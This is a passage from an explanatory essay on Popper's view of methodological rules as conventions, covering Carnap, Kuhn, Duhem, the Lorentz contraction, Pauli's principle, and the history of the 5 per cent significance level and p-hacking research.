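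Carnap also distinguished the factual question of whether a sentence has meaning in an existing language from the practical question of whether to include such a sentence in a new language. This partly answers Preston's objection that a naturalist can discover which conventions people follow, because Carnap allows for discoveries about existing languages and denies only that they settle how to build a new one.

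Once Carnap regarded the criterion as a proposal, he could ask which sentences scientists needed. Some useful ones can be neither proved nor refuted by observation. "Every metal has a melting point" has the form

∀x∃y M(x, y),

meaning that for every metal x there is a temperature y at which x melts. Nobody can examine every piece of metal, so no observations prove it. If a metal has not melted at the highest temperature a furnace can reach, it may still melt at a higher one, so no observations refute it either. But each metal that melts adds some support. Carnap therefore chose a language that allows any number of "for every" and "there is" clauses, and required only that some possible observation could add to or reduce our confidence in a sentence.

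Popper was not satisfied. He thought that Carnap still hoped to build a language of science in which nobody could express metaphysics, and he tried to show that this was impossible. His proof, in *Conjectures and Refutations*, uses only simple physical predicates. Let Pos(a, b) mean that a thing a occupies a place that includes b, and let Put(a, b, c) mean that a can put the thing b into the place c. Then

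a is omnipresent ≡ ∀b Pos(a, b)
a is omnipotent ≡ ∀b∀c Put(a, b, c).

Popper extended this to omniscience by adding two predicates, one for making an utterance and one for being asked a question. He thus stated in physical terms that an all-powerful, all-knowing personal spirit exists. The argument works against anyone who hopes to keep theology out of science by grammar alone. It has less force against Carnap's position in 1937, which was only that he would not want equivalents for many or perhaps most of the sentences in metaphysicians' books.

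Popper admitted that another of his criticisms, of the doctrine that all philosophy is the analysis of language, no longer applied to *Testability and Meaning*, because Carnap had replaced the doctrine with a proposal. He then complained that Carnap had given no reasons for adopting the proposal. Asking for such reasons would not have been useful while the doctrine passed for a fact.

In a later footnote to *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper observed that Carnap's 1950 theory of probability gave every universal law a probability of zero, and that Carnap concluded that science could do very well without laws. Popper thought this was very like the position he had criticised in 1934. Carnap had not gone back to calling laws meaningless, however. The important difference is that he now reached his conclusion by a calculation whose assumptions other people could reject.

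### Rules mistaken for truths about the world

A rule of method can also turn into a dogma when people mistake it for a description of nature. Popper's best example is the principle of causality, which he states as the claim that every event can be causally explained. For him, explaining an event causally means deducing a description of it from general laws and the particular circumstances. If a thread can hold only one pound and somebody hangs two pounds on it, we can deduce that it will break.

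In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argues that the principle is trivial if "can" means only that such a deduction is logically possible, because we can always invent a law from which to deduce the event, such as "All threads break on the day this one broke". If the principle means that strict laws govern every event, it is a claim about the world, but no observation could refute it, because physicists who fail to find the law behind an event may not have looked far enough. Its logical form, "for every event there is a law", is the same as that of the sentence about melting points.

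Popper therefore classed the principle of causality as metaphysical, neither accepting nor rejecting it. In its place he proposed the rule that scientists should not give up looking for laws or trying to explain events causally. He credited the philosopher Heinrich Gomperz with treating causality as a rule or decision as early as 1907.

The difference mattered in the 1930s because quantum mechanics seemed to show that some events, such as the decay of a particular atom, have no exact cause. Schlick concluded that it was impossible to look for a formula that would predict them exactly. Someone convinced that every event must have a cause would conclude that quantum mechanics was unfinished. Both believed they knew a general fact about nature that settled whether to keep looking. If causality is a rule, a physicist can keep looking without believing there is anything to find, and can stop when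 the search seems a waste of time. Popper did not think the new physics had given any reason to stop. Still, his rule depends on the facts more than he admits here, because following it would have little point in a world without laws.

Popper's other example is scientific objectivity, which he interprets as the rule that scientists should accept only statements that different people can test. Someone who mistakes this rule for a description of what scientists do may come to believe that scientists' statements are objective simply because scientists made them, and then see no need to check them. Popper suggests that most of the interesting problems of theoretical philosophy are really problems of method in this sense. His two examples show that the mistake is possible, but they are not enough to establish this larger claim.

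### Whether science needs some dogma

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn defended dogma in *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963). He argued that science students learn from textbooks full of solved problems, and that nobody expects them to weigh rival theories. They come to share a firm commitment to one way of doing research. Kuhn thought this commitment was useful as well as normal, because it leads scientists to work on problems they have a good chance of solving, and in enough detail to notice when something goes wrong.

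Two episodes from astronomy support him. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept their faith in Newton's laws and found Neptune. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to that discovery, reported that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving about 38 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's laws predicted. He suggested that unseen matter was responsible, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan, which did not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity. Nobody without a strong commitment to Newton's laws would have worked out their consequences in such detail or worried about so small a discrepancy.

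Popper partly agreed. His 1934 book already included a rule against dropping a well-tested theory without good reason. In a reply to Kuhn published in 1970, he wrote that the dogmatic scientist has an important role, because if scientists give in to criticism too easily they never find out how strong their theories are. But he thought Kuhn's typical scientist, who never questions the framework he was taught, had been badly educated. Scientists can persist with a theory in the way Popper defended while knowing what would make them give it up.

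The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom, in *Popper's Critical Rationalism* (2011), argues that the most important questions about scientific method concern groups rather than individuals, and that science needs dogmatism as well as criticism. In a paper on Kuhn and Popper from the same year, he says that both assumed all scientists should behave in much the same way at any given time. But a group can let some members develop and defend the dominant theory while others attack it. He thinks the question then becomes how a group should balance the two. That question is hard to answer, and any answer would itself be a convention, but his proposal removes much of the conflict between Kuhn and Popper.

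These arguments are mainly about theories, but they also apply to rules of method. A surgeon scrubs her hands before an operation without asking each morning whether the rule is justified, and her patients are better off for it. Other people compare scrubbing with alcohol rubs and change the rule when they find something better. Her unquestioning obedience does no harm because they still treat the rule as a proposal.

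Rowbottom's arrangement needs critics whose objections the defenders can understand and who can eventually change the group's mind. Le Verrier's supporters had such critics, since anyone with a telescope could look for Vulcan and report not finding it. A strict defender of the verifiability criterion would have none, because he would regard every objection to it as meaningless.

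## Popper's alternative: rules as open proposals

In section 11 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, directly after his attack on the naturalistic view, Popper describes his own rules of method as "the rules of the game of empirical science" and compares them with the rules of chess. Few people would count the rules of chess as part of logic, though a study of them might be called "The Logic of Chess". Popper explains his book's title in the same way.

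A chess player who moves a bishop like a rook has broken a rule but has not said anything false, and other players can refuse to go on. Popper wanted to take the same view of a physicist who shields a theory from every test.

The comparison also helps show how facts bear on conventions. In chess, a player may claim a draw when fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. During the twentieth century, analysts found endings in which the stronger side can force a win but needs more than fifty moves. The International Chess Federation allowed extra moves in some of these endings, then went back to fifty for all of them in 1992. The facts the analysts discovered gave the federation a reason to reconsider its rule, but it still had to decide how long players should have to go on.

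### Two sample rules and the rule above them

Popper gives two examples of rules of method:

- Testing has no end. Anyone who decides that a scientific statement needs no more tests, and counts it as finally verified, "retires from the game".
- Once a hypothesis has stood up to tests, scientists may not drop it without good reason. It is a good reason that somebody has refuted one of its consequences, or has proposed a more testable hypothesis to replace it.

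Popper admits that such rules are mostly obvious and says that nobody should expect profound truths from methodology. Under his rule that testing has no end, people may stop testing a statement and accept it, as long as they could test it further.

Above these he puts a supreme rule, that scientists must design all the others so that they do not protect any statement in science against falsification. The journal editor who wants to publish only results that a second laboratory has repeated could break this rule. If an expensive experiment contradicts a popular theory and nobody can afford to repeat it, the report never appears, and her policy protects the theory. She could avoid this by publishing unrepeated results with a warning.

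Popper says that the other rules do not follow from the supreme rule by strict logic. People construct them to apply the criterion of falsifiability in practice. Similarly, a building regulation may require that everyone can escape from a fire, but an architect cannot deduce from it where to put the stairs, and several designs would do.

The rule that testing has no end nearly follows from the supreme rule, because a theory that nobody will agree to test again is no longer falsifiable in practice. The rule against dropping tested hypotheses is much less closely connected to it. Someone who abandoned all his theories every week would not be protecting any of them from falsification, but he would never keep one long enough to find out what is wrong with it.

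Rules can also be in tension with each other. Popper counts a theory as falsified only if scientists have found a reproducible effect that refutes it, and have proposed and tested a low-level hypothesis describing that effect. A few stray reports are not enough. The biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how often somebody has to reproduce an effect, and Popper answered that in some cases it is "not even once". If a visitor reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, anyone can go and look, and if the birds have since died, one can still question witnesses and examine documents. Popper's two requirements make theories harder to refute, so they may seem to conflict with the supreme rule. But without them, scientists could drop a good theory because of one misread instrument.

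### How to argue for a convention

Popper thought that people could argue about a rule even if it is neither true nor false, provided they had some purpose in common. They can state the purpose, work out what follows from adopting the rule, look for contradictions, and compare the results with those of rival proposals. He wrote that if any method can justify conventions of method, it is this one.

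In a later footnote, Popper added that critics who find a fault in a rival theory should seriously try to find the same fault in their own. This rule is awkward for him, because he had complained that the verifiability criterion excluded the laws of physics, and his own falsifiability criterion excludes Carnap's sentence about melting points. Popper can answer that he calls the sentence metaphysical, not meaningless, and a chemist can then decide whether she accepts that classification.

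In 1934 Popper held that the choice of purpose, by contrast, was ultimately a decision "going beyond rational argument". He expected two kinds of reader to reject his proposals. Some, like Dingler, wanted science to be a system of absolutely certain truths. Others, like the Austrian philosopher Othmar Spann, found the essence of science in its dignity. Popper did not reply that his own aims were the true aims of science, because that would have been the dogmatism he had criticised in the positivists. He admitted that "value judgments and predilections" had guided him. He hoped to appeal to people who valued logical rigour and freedom from dogmatism, and who enjoyed discoveries that raised new and unexpected questions.

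This is an honest position, but it gives Dingler no reason to change his mind. Popper later seems to have wanted more, since he added a note saying that reasonable discussion is always possible between people who are interested in truth and pay attention to each other. Critics have asked whether his rules are arbitrary because they still rest partly on decisions. Some have tried to do without these decisions. Dierig (2021), in *Falsifikationismus ohne Festsetzungen* ("falsificationism without stipulations"), argues that the main innovations of Popper's philosophy of science do not depend on his conventionalism.

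### Conventions about laws and conventions about rules

Popper names the French mathematician Henri Poincaré and Duhem as the chief representatives of conventionalism about the laws of nature. On his account, conventionalists explain the striking simplicity of the laws of physics by saying that we made the laws ourselves. In their view, the laws define an artificial world of concepts rather than describe nature, and no observation can refute them, because we need them to decide what counts as a good observation. For example, a clock is accurate only if its movements fit the mechanics we have already adopted.

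In his best-known example, Poincaré considered what physicists should do if measurements of distant stars seemed to conflict with Euclidean geometry. They could give up that geometry, or keep it and say that light does not travel exactly in straight lines. He expected everybody to keep it because it was more convenient. Physicists who accepted Einstein's general theory of relativity gave it up.

Popper's example is the law that lead melts at about 335 °C. The philosopher Hans Cornelius held that this melting point is part of what "lead" means, so a metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would not be lead. Popper replied that the law is a claim about an element with a certain atomic structure, whatever we call it, and that this claim could be false.

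Popper did not think he could refute conventionalism, which he called self-contained and defensible. He credited it with recognising how much planning and theory go into an experiment, but he objected to its aim. When science develops slowly, a conventionalist and a falsificationist may never notice that they disagree. Their disagreement appears in a crisis, when new results threaten the established system. Popper hoped to learn something new from such results, whereas the conventionalist Dingler saw the new physics as the "total collapse of science".

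Popper caught the conventionalists in a mistake he had also found in the positivists. The conventionalists said we should choose the simplest system, but they did not notice that their idea of simplicity was itself a convention. Because it was, they could not use it to show that their choice of laws was not arbitrary.

Popper lets scientists decide on rules of method and on which basic statements to accept, but not on whether a universal law is true. He compares accepting a basic statement to a jury's verdict. Jurors follow an agreed procedure to decide a question of fact, such as whether the accused was in the house that night. Their agreement does not make the verdict true, and a higher court can quash it. In the same way, scientists agree that a pointer stood at a certain mark, and this agreement can lead them to reject a theory. Conventionalists instead decide on the theory itself.

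Popper's grouping is not quite fair to Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses at once, and that physicists need good sense to choose which one to give up. Popper agreed with much of this, writing that a failed prediction counts against the whole system used to derive it, and that often only "scientific instinct" suggests which part to change. Duhem did reject Einstein's special theory of relativity, as a stubborn conventionalist might. But Aguilar Sandoval (2025), in *Pierre Duhem's rejection of special relativity*, traces the rejection to Duhem's view of scientific concepts, and quotes the philosopher Donald Gillies's remark that Duhem's philosophy could be read as supporting Einstein.

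### Four stratagems and the answers to them

Popper grants that there is always some way to save a theory from refutation, so we cannot tell from its logical form alone whether it is empirical. We also have to know how people treat it. He proposes that scientists decide never to save a threatened theory by a "conventionalist stratagem". When they find that somebody has done so, they should test the theory again. He lists four stratagems and says there may be more.

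| Stratagem | Popper's answer |
|---|---|
| Add an auxiliary hypothesis ad hoc | Accept it only if it makes the system more testable |
| Change a definition | Allow the change if it is useful, but treat the result as a new system and test it again |
| Doubt the experimenter | Accept a testable result, or reject it because of counter-experiments |
| Doubt the theoretician, who has supposedly missed a derivation | Disregard derivations that nobody has yet found |

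For the last of these, Popper mentions Dingler's belief that somebody would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. Anyone who believes this can blame every failure on physicists who have not been clever enough to find the derivation.

A change of definition can be legitimate. Chemists used to treat atomic weight as a fixed property of each element. In 1914 the American chemist Theodore Richards and his colleague Max Lembert reported that lead from radioactive minerals was lighter than ordinary lead. Chemists could have insisted that the lighter metal was not lead. Instead they came to define elements by nuclear charge, and did so openly. The new definition allowed atoms of one element to differ in weight, which led to many further experiments. Popper's rule forbids only changing a definition silently while claiming that the old theory has survived.

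It can also be right to doubt an experimenter. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported that light travelled at slightly different speeds in different directions on Mount Wilson in California, which would have refuted special relativity. According to *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction* (Giovanelli, 2017), physicists had no widely accepted explanation of his readings until 1954. Popper thought they were entitled to reject Miller's result long before that, without saying exactly what had gone wrong, because other experiments contradicted it.

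The rule about auxiliary hypotheses depends on comparing how testable different systems are. For simple cases, Popper counts how many observations it takes to refute a theory. We can draw a circle through any three points not in a straight line, so three sightings of a planet cannot refute the claim that its orbit is a circle, but a fourth may. We can fit an ellipse to as many as five suitable points, so refuting the claim that the orbit is an ellipse takes at least six sightings. The circle hypothesis is therefore more testable. Popper thought this helped Kepler, who started with circles, found they were wrong, and could then look for something better.

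Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, rejects the idea that scientists "avoid" refutations in this way. His main case is Neptune. Astronomers knew very little about the region beyond Uranus, and they had assumed for convenience, with little reason to believe it, that there was no other planet there. On Bamford's view, they never had even a provisional refutation of Newton's law to avoid. This seems right about Neptune, but Popper's rule is still useful when people have good grounds for everything except the theory they are trying to keep.

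### The contraction hypothesis

Popper's example of an unsatisfactory auxiliary hypothesis comes from physics before relativity. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, through which the Earth moved. In 1887 the American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along paths at right angles, and recombined them, so that any change in the difference between the travel times would shift a pattern of bright and dark bands.

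If L is the length of each path, c the speed of light in the ether and v the speed of the apparatus, the travel times there and back should be

t₁ = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion,
t₂ = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it.

The light moving along the direction of motion should take slightly longer. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so v²/c² is only about one hundred-millionth, but the apparatus was sensitive enough to detect an effect this small. Michelson and Morley expected the pattern to shift by about 0.4 of a band when they turned the apparatus, but it shifted by less than a twentieth of that.

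The Irish physicist George FitzGerald in 1889, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz in 1892, proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). If we put the shorter length into the formula for t₁, the two times become equal. At its orbital speed, the Earth would shrink by about six centimetres. Lorentz thought bodies would shrink because the forces holding them together were electromagnetic, and motion through the ether would affect those forces.

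In 1934 Popper wrote that this contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. He saw the advance in Einstein's special theory of relativity, which predicted new effects. Many people shared this view, but Reichenbach had already rejected it. According to Giovanelli, Reichenbach argued in 1925 that the contraction was not ad hoc, and that Einstein's theory needed it as much as Lorentz's did, since both predict that a moving rod is shorter than classical physics would allow.

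The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum corrected Popper in 1959. He pointed to an experiment that the American physicists Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published in 1932, two years before Popper's book. They used paths of unequal length, L₁ and L₂. If bodies shrink and nothing else changes, the difference between the travel times is

2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)).

When the lengths are equal, this is zero at every speed. When they are unequal, it depends on v, so the pattern should shift as the Earth's speed through the ether changes over the day and the year. Kennedy and Thorndike found no such shift. The contraction hypothesis therefore had a testable consequence of its own, which was false. A defender of the ether could save the hypothesis by adding that moving clocks also run slow by the same factor.

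Popper accepted the correction in a footnote, calling his claim "a mistake", but added that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity and could still illustrate "degrees of adhocness". In 1934 he had held that the contraction hypothesis had no new consequences, and now he held that it had fewer than special relativity. This change makes his rule harder to apply, since scientists have to judge how much testability a hypothesis adds. In 1972 he wrote that ad hoc hypotheses cannot be compared for testability in this way, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote.

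In *Independent Testability* (1980), the philosopher Ronald Laymon disputes Grünbaum's example, arguing that the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment is not different enough from Michelson and Morley's. In his view, practical difficulties prevent it from testing the ether theory without the contraction, and if we ignore them, it becomes another version of the earlier experiment. If Laymon is right, Popper gave up his original claim too quickly.

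The rule has a deeper problem. Popper explains an increase in testability by saying that the new system "rules out more than it did previously". Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, sets out Grünbaum's objection to this, using the discovery of Neptune, which should be an easy case. The old system assumed seven planets and the new one assumes eight. Each therefore rules out things that the other allows, so the new system doesn't simply rule out everything the old one did and more. Popper also proposed measuring a theory's content as one minus its probability, but he thought that every universal theory has a probability of zero, so they would all have the same content.

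Worrall still thinks Popper's idea has some merit. Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law that falling bodies have constant acceleration, because gravity gets stronger as a body approaches the Earth. But the acceleration of a stone falling from the Leaning Tower of Pisa changes by less than one part in 50,000, which Galileo could not have measured. Newton's theory entails a close substitute for Galileo's law and also covers the planets, so it has more content in a sense that matters, even though it does not contain the old law.

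We can also prefer relativity without calling the contraction ad hoc. In *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002), the historian of physics Michel Janssen defends this preference with a common-cause argument. Lorentz needed all the laws governing matter and light to share a certain mathematical form, but he had no single explanation for why they would. In special relativity, they share it because they all reflect the structure of space and time.

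### Pauli's exclusion principle

Popper's example of a good auxiliary hypothesis is the exclusion principle, which the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1925. Physicists already described each electron in an atom by a set of quantum numbers. Pauli used four and added that no two electrons in the same atom can have the same values for all four. For a shell with main quantum number n, the other three numbers allow 2n² combinations, so the innermost shell can hold 2 electrons, the next 8, and the next 18.

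Like the contraction, Pauli's exclusion principle was meant to account for facts that physicists already knew, including the arrangement of the periodic table. But it also ruled out a great deal. For example, lithium's three electrons can never all be in the innermost shell. The older quantum theory had no general rule against this. Grünbaum's objection also has less force here, because Pauli could add his prohibition without first denying something in the theory. Popper's rule is easier to apply when a scientist adds a restriction than when she replaces one assumption with another.

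The three views differ as follows:

| | Naturalistic view | Conventionalism | Falsificationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of nature | Generalisations from observation, or, for Schlick, instructions for forming statements | Definitions that we create and may keep whatever happens | Guesses about the world that may be false |
| Rules of method | Facts about how scientists proceed | Choose the simplest system | Proposals that people judge by their consequences |
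| A failed prediction | Find out how scientists usually respond | Keep the law and adjust something else | Check that others can reproduce the result, then change the system only in ways that make it more testable |

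## A convention with a traceable history: the 5 per cent significance level

Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. The British statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this limit in 1925 and said he chose it for convenience. Nobody had reason to mistake it for a discovery, so its later history is a useful test of Popper's claim that conventions tend to become dogmas when people do not notice that they are conventions. Popper needed such limits himself, because without them his criterion of demarcation would exclude much of physics from science.

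### Why no run of tosses refutes a probability

If a coin that is said to be fair lands heads a hundred times running, everybody will stop believing that it is fair. But a fair coin can do this, and almost certainly will if tossed for long enough. Popper concluded that a probability hypothesis contradicts no finite set of observations. Waiting for several such runs does not help, because together they are just one longer unusual run. Yet physicists used probability hypotheses with great success, and Popper admitted that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his ideas about method.

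Without some restriction, people could explain anything by chance. Popper imagined a theory in which particles move at random, and the law of gravity only seems to hold because, in our period of history, the particles happen to move as it requires. Such a period is extremely improbable, but if the world lasts long enough, we should expect one.

Popper therefore proposed a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. The molecules in a small volume of gas might by chance all withdraw into one corner. A physicist who saw this would be unable to repeat it, so she could not tell whether she had made a mistake. But if she could produce it at will, the rule would require her to reject the hypothesis that the molecules move at random.

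This still leaves the question of how improbable a result must be before it counts against a hypothesis. Popper thought that physicists hardly need to answer it, because they deal with such large numbers. In n tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will usually lie within

z / (2√n)

of one half, where z is 1.96 if "usually" means 95 per cent of the time, and 4.89 if it means all but one time in a million. For 10²⁰ tosses, roughly the scale of the molecules in a few cubic centimetres of air, these margins are about 1 and 2.4 parts in ten billion. No instrument would notice the difference, so it does not matter which limit the physicist has in mind.

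For 100 tosses, however, the margins are about 10 and 24 percentage points, and the choice matters a great deal. The table gives the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin will produce a number of heads at least as far from 50, in either direction, as the result in the first column.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.057 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
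| 61 | 0.035 | Reject | Keep | Keep |
| 64 | 0.007 | Reject | Reject | Keep |
| 65 | 0.004 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Nothing about the coin determines which column to use. Most experiments in biology, medicine and psychology are more like the hundred tosses than the gas, so researchers in those fields need a convention. Popper left the matter to mathematical statistics in a later footnote, and Fisher, working in that field, had already suggested an answer.

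### Fisher's limit

Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, where experimenters wanted to know whether a difference between two plots came from the fertiliser or from chance variation in the soil. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) noted that a normally distributed quantity lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from its average one time in 20, and wrote that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit". He rounded 1.96 up to 2, which meant that chance alone would give an experimenter a false lead only about once in 22 trials. He warned that experimenters would still miss small effects if they had too few data.

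Many scientists already measured errors in "probable errors", each about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and treated a difference of three probable errors as noteworthy. Fisher observed that this threshold was nearly the same as his own limit.

He was equally open about the choice elsewhere in the book. He wrote that researchers do not usually want the exact probability, only to know whether a result is open to suspicion, and that they will seldom go wrong if they "draw a conventional line at .05". His former student David Jones quotes this passage in *In Defense of R. A. Fisher* (2010), written to correct critics who blamed Fisher for other people's rigid use of the limit.

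The following year, in *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) told readers who wanted a stricter level that they could use 2 per cent or 1 per cent. He preferred the "low standard" of 5 per cent and ignored results that did not reach it. But he regarded a fact as established only if a well-designed experiment rarely failed to reach this level, so for him a single significant result was mainly a reason to repeat the experiment. This view is close to Popper's later demand for a reproducible effect.

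By 1929 Fisher was describing the limit as "common practice", though he still called it "arbitrary, but convenient" in a passage quoted in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a post on a statistics weblog. In 1935, ten years after the limit was proposed, he wrote that experimenters usually took 5 per cent as their standard, and showed how this affected the design of an experiment. A woman claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. With three cups of each kind, a guesser would get them all right one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three cups out of six. Fisher thought this experiment would be useless to anyone who ignored results as probable as that. With four cups of each kind, a guesser succeeds only one time in 70.

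### Neyman and Pearson on the costs of error

The Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson gave a reason for choosing one limit over another. Neyman and Pearson (1928) treated testing as a way of deciding whether a sample came from a certain population. In 1933 they distinguished two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and keeping a false one, and compared them to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Which error is worse in a trial depends on the punishment and the danger to the public, so they left the balance between the two errors to the investigator.

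The choice of limit has to balance the risk of calling a fair coin biased against the risk of missing a biased one. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone who tosses it 100 times and uses the 5 per cent limit detects this bias only about 46 per cent of the time. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, she wrongly calls fewer fair coins biased but detects this biased one only about 18 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the power of a test. She can increase it without relaxing the limit only by tossing the coin more often or making the experiment more precise.

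Neyman (1957) complained that many experimenters had lost sight of power. He described a test as a "rule of inductive behaviour", which tells people when to reject a hypothesis, not how strongly to believe it. Popper's rules of method are similar in this respect. Neyman and Pearson also gave people who disagreed over the significance level a way to argue about it, by comparing how serious it would be to reject a true hypothesis or to keep a false one.

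Fisher thought that Neyman's error rates suited a factory deciding whether to accept batches of goods, but not a scientist trying to learn from an experiment. In 1956 he wrote that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" that he applies every year and in all circumstances, because he considers each case in the light of his evidence and his ideas. This is hard to reconcile with his remark thirty years earlier that he ignored all results that failed to reach the 5 per cent level. By 1956, many scientists had come to use a fixed level.

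### From a convenience to a condition of publication

Fisher's textbook helped to spread the 5 per cent limit. His tables gave values only for selected probabilities, and before computers it was easier to check whether a result passed one of these than to calculate its exact probability. Yates (1951), in *The Influence of Statistical Methods for Research Workers on the Development*, credited the book with "a complete revolution in the statistical methods employed in scientific research". Yates had succeeded Fisher at Rothamsted and admired him, but thought that researchers had come to focus too much on significance tests and too little on the size of the effects.

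Journals then made the limit matter for researchers' careers. In 1959 the American statistician Theodore Sterling examined a year of articles in four psychology journals. Of the 294 that used significance tests, 286 (97 per cent) reported a significant result at the 5 per cent level. Sterling pointed out that if many researchers test the same false idea, some will get a significant result by chance, and readers will see only those results. In 1962 Arthur Melton, the editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, wrote that he had been reluctant to publish main findings that reached only 5 per cent, and preferred 1 per cent. Editors could evidently change the number, but researchers still had to pass some fixed limit to be published.

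### Results just past the limit

A researcher who needs a significant result can usually find several ways to analyse the same data. Suppose she gets 60 heads, with a probability of 0.057. She can then count only an excess of heads as evidence of bias, which halves the probability to 0.028. If she always chose the direction after seeing which way the coin leaned, she would declare a fair coin biased about 9 per cent of the time, while reporting a limit of 5 per cent. Trying a second, independent measurement has a similar effect. When there is no real effect to find, the chance that at least one of the two passes is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent. Critics call this p-hacking, after the p-value, the statisticians' name for the probability in the coin table.

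If people do this often, published p-values should be unusually common just below 0.05. In 2012 the psychologists E. J. Masicampo and Daniel Lalande examined 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from three leading psychology journals, and found more between 0.045 and 0.05 than a smooth curve fitted to the values predicted. The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected in 2015 that a single curve was the wrong comparison. Journals leave out many results above 0.05, so we should expect a sudden drop there even if nobody has manipulated anything.

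Hartgerink, van Aert and colleagues (2016) repeated the search with 258,050 results from 30,710 psychology articles. They found an excess of p-values just below 0.05 in three of eight journals, but it disappeared when they recalculated the p-values from the other numbers reported in the articles. The excess was partly due to researchers rounding values slightly above 0.05 down to it. It is therefore weaker evidence for p-hacking than Masicampo and Lalande thought, though researchers who round 0.054 down to 0.05 clearly care about the limit.

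The evidence from economics is stronger. In *Star Wars* (2016), Abel Brodeur, Mathias Lé, Marc Sangnier and Yanos Zylberberg examined about 50,000 tests from three leading journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05, and estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the barely significant results had come from the higher range. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes compared research methods across 13,440 tests from 25 economics journals in 2015. Randomised experiments showed little sign of the problem. It was worst in studies using instrumental variables, which are outside factors that influence a cause and are used to estimate its effect. This method leaves the researcher many choices, and almost a quarter of the marginally significant claims based on it were misleading.

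The 2020 version of *Methods Matter* covered more than 21,000 tests. In a 2022 comment, Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz showed that rounding had distorted some of its results. If an article reports an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, their ratio seems to be exactly 2, just past the 5 per cent limit, but the unrounded figures could put it on either side. When Kranz and Pütz allowed for this, the excess at the limit disappeared for one of the suspect methods but remained for instrumental variables.

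These studies cannot easily show whether authors or journals are responsible for the clustering. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023), by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, examined manuscripts submitted to a single economics journal and found that results already clustered at the significance threshold before any editor had seen them. Reviewers preferred significant results, but editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without sending them to reviewers, and peer review made little difference to the overall distribution. A reanalysis of the data by de Gendre and Salamanca supported these main claims. The clustering therefore seems to come largely from authors, who know that reviewers prefer significant results.

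Placebo tests are a useful check because researchers hope to find nothing. An economist might, for example, look for the effect of a new benefit on people who could not claim it. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2024), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, examined 377 papers with such tests. If none of the placebos had any effect, 5 per cent of the tests should still have been significant by chance, but only 3.1 per cent were. Researchers had apparently left out some of the significant results. An excess of significant results could partly reflect real effects, but this shortage is difficult to explain without selective reporting.

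The largest recent study, Bogdan's *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), suggests that psychology's results have improved. Bogdan collected p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024 and calculated what share of each article's significant p-values lay between 0.01 and 0.05. This share should be 80 per cent if there is no real effect, and about 26 per cent if there is one and the study has 80 per cent power. The average share fell from 32 per cent before 2012 to nearly 26 per cent in 2024. In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan attributes this partly to larger samples. In social psychology, the median sample grew from 80–100 people to about 250.

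This does not prove that researchers manipulate their results less than they used to. *Trends in the Distribution of P Values in Epidemiology Journals* covers 25,288 p-values from 2000 to 2024 and also shows a fall in the share just below 0.05, but it attributes the fall to greater statistical power rather than less p-hacking. Larger samples are still an improvement, since they help researchers detect real effects.

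### Did Popper's ideas help create the sense of a crisis?

Psychologists began to speak of a "replication crisis" in the early 2010s, after several well-known results failed to replicate. In 2015 a large team that had repeated 100 psychology studies judged only 39 per cent of the effects to have replicated. Many reformers appealed to Popper, but Rubin (2025) argues in *The replication crisis is less of a “crisis” in Lakatos’ philosophy* that following Popper may be partly responsible for the sense of crisis.

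Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, compares Popper with the philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics. On Rubin's reading, Popper treats a theory as a general statement with no causal claim, such as "all swans are white", which a black swan refutes. Lakatos thought a scientific theory should include a cause, as in "being a swan makes a bird white". A black swan does not refute this theory, because something else may have interfered. A Lakatosian who fails to replicate a result can therefore keep the theory, look for a relevant difference between the two studies, and test whether that difference matters. He would see a crisis only if this approach kept failing to produce successful new predictions.

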